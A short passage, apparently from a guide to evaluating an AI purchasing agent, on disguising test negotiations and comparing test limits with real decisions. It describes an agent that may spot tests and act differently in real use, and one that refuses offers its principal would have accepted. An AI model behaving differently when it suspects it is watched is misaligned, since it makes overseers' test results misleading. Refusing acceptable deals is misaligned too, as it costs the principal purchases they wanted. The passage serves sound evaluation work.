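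The designer can make a test harder to spot by varying the wording, using real listings and spreading probes among ordinary negotiations. The designer can also take a real message thread, change only the final price, and see what the agent does next. The agent may still notice, so the designer should compare its limit in tests with its decisions in actual use. If it stops buying at $60 in tests but later pays $64 for the same principal, the test result was misleading.

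Refusals in actual use need checking as well, since they leave no purchase for the principal to review. The agent could occasionally ask the principal whether they would have accepted an offer it refused, such as a final price of $57 for a bicycle. A yes would show that the agent's limit was too low, although the bicycle may already be gone.
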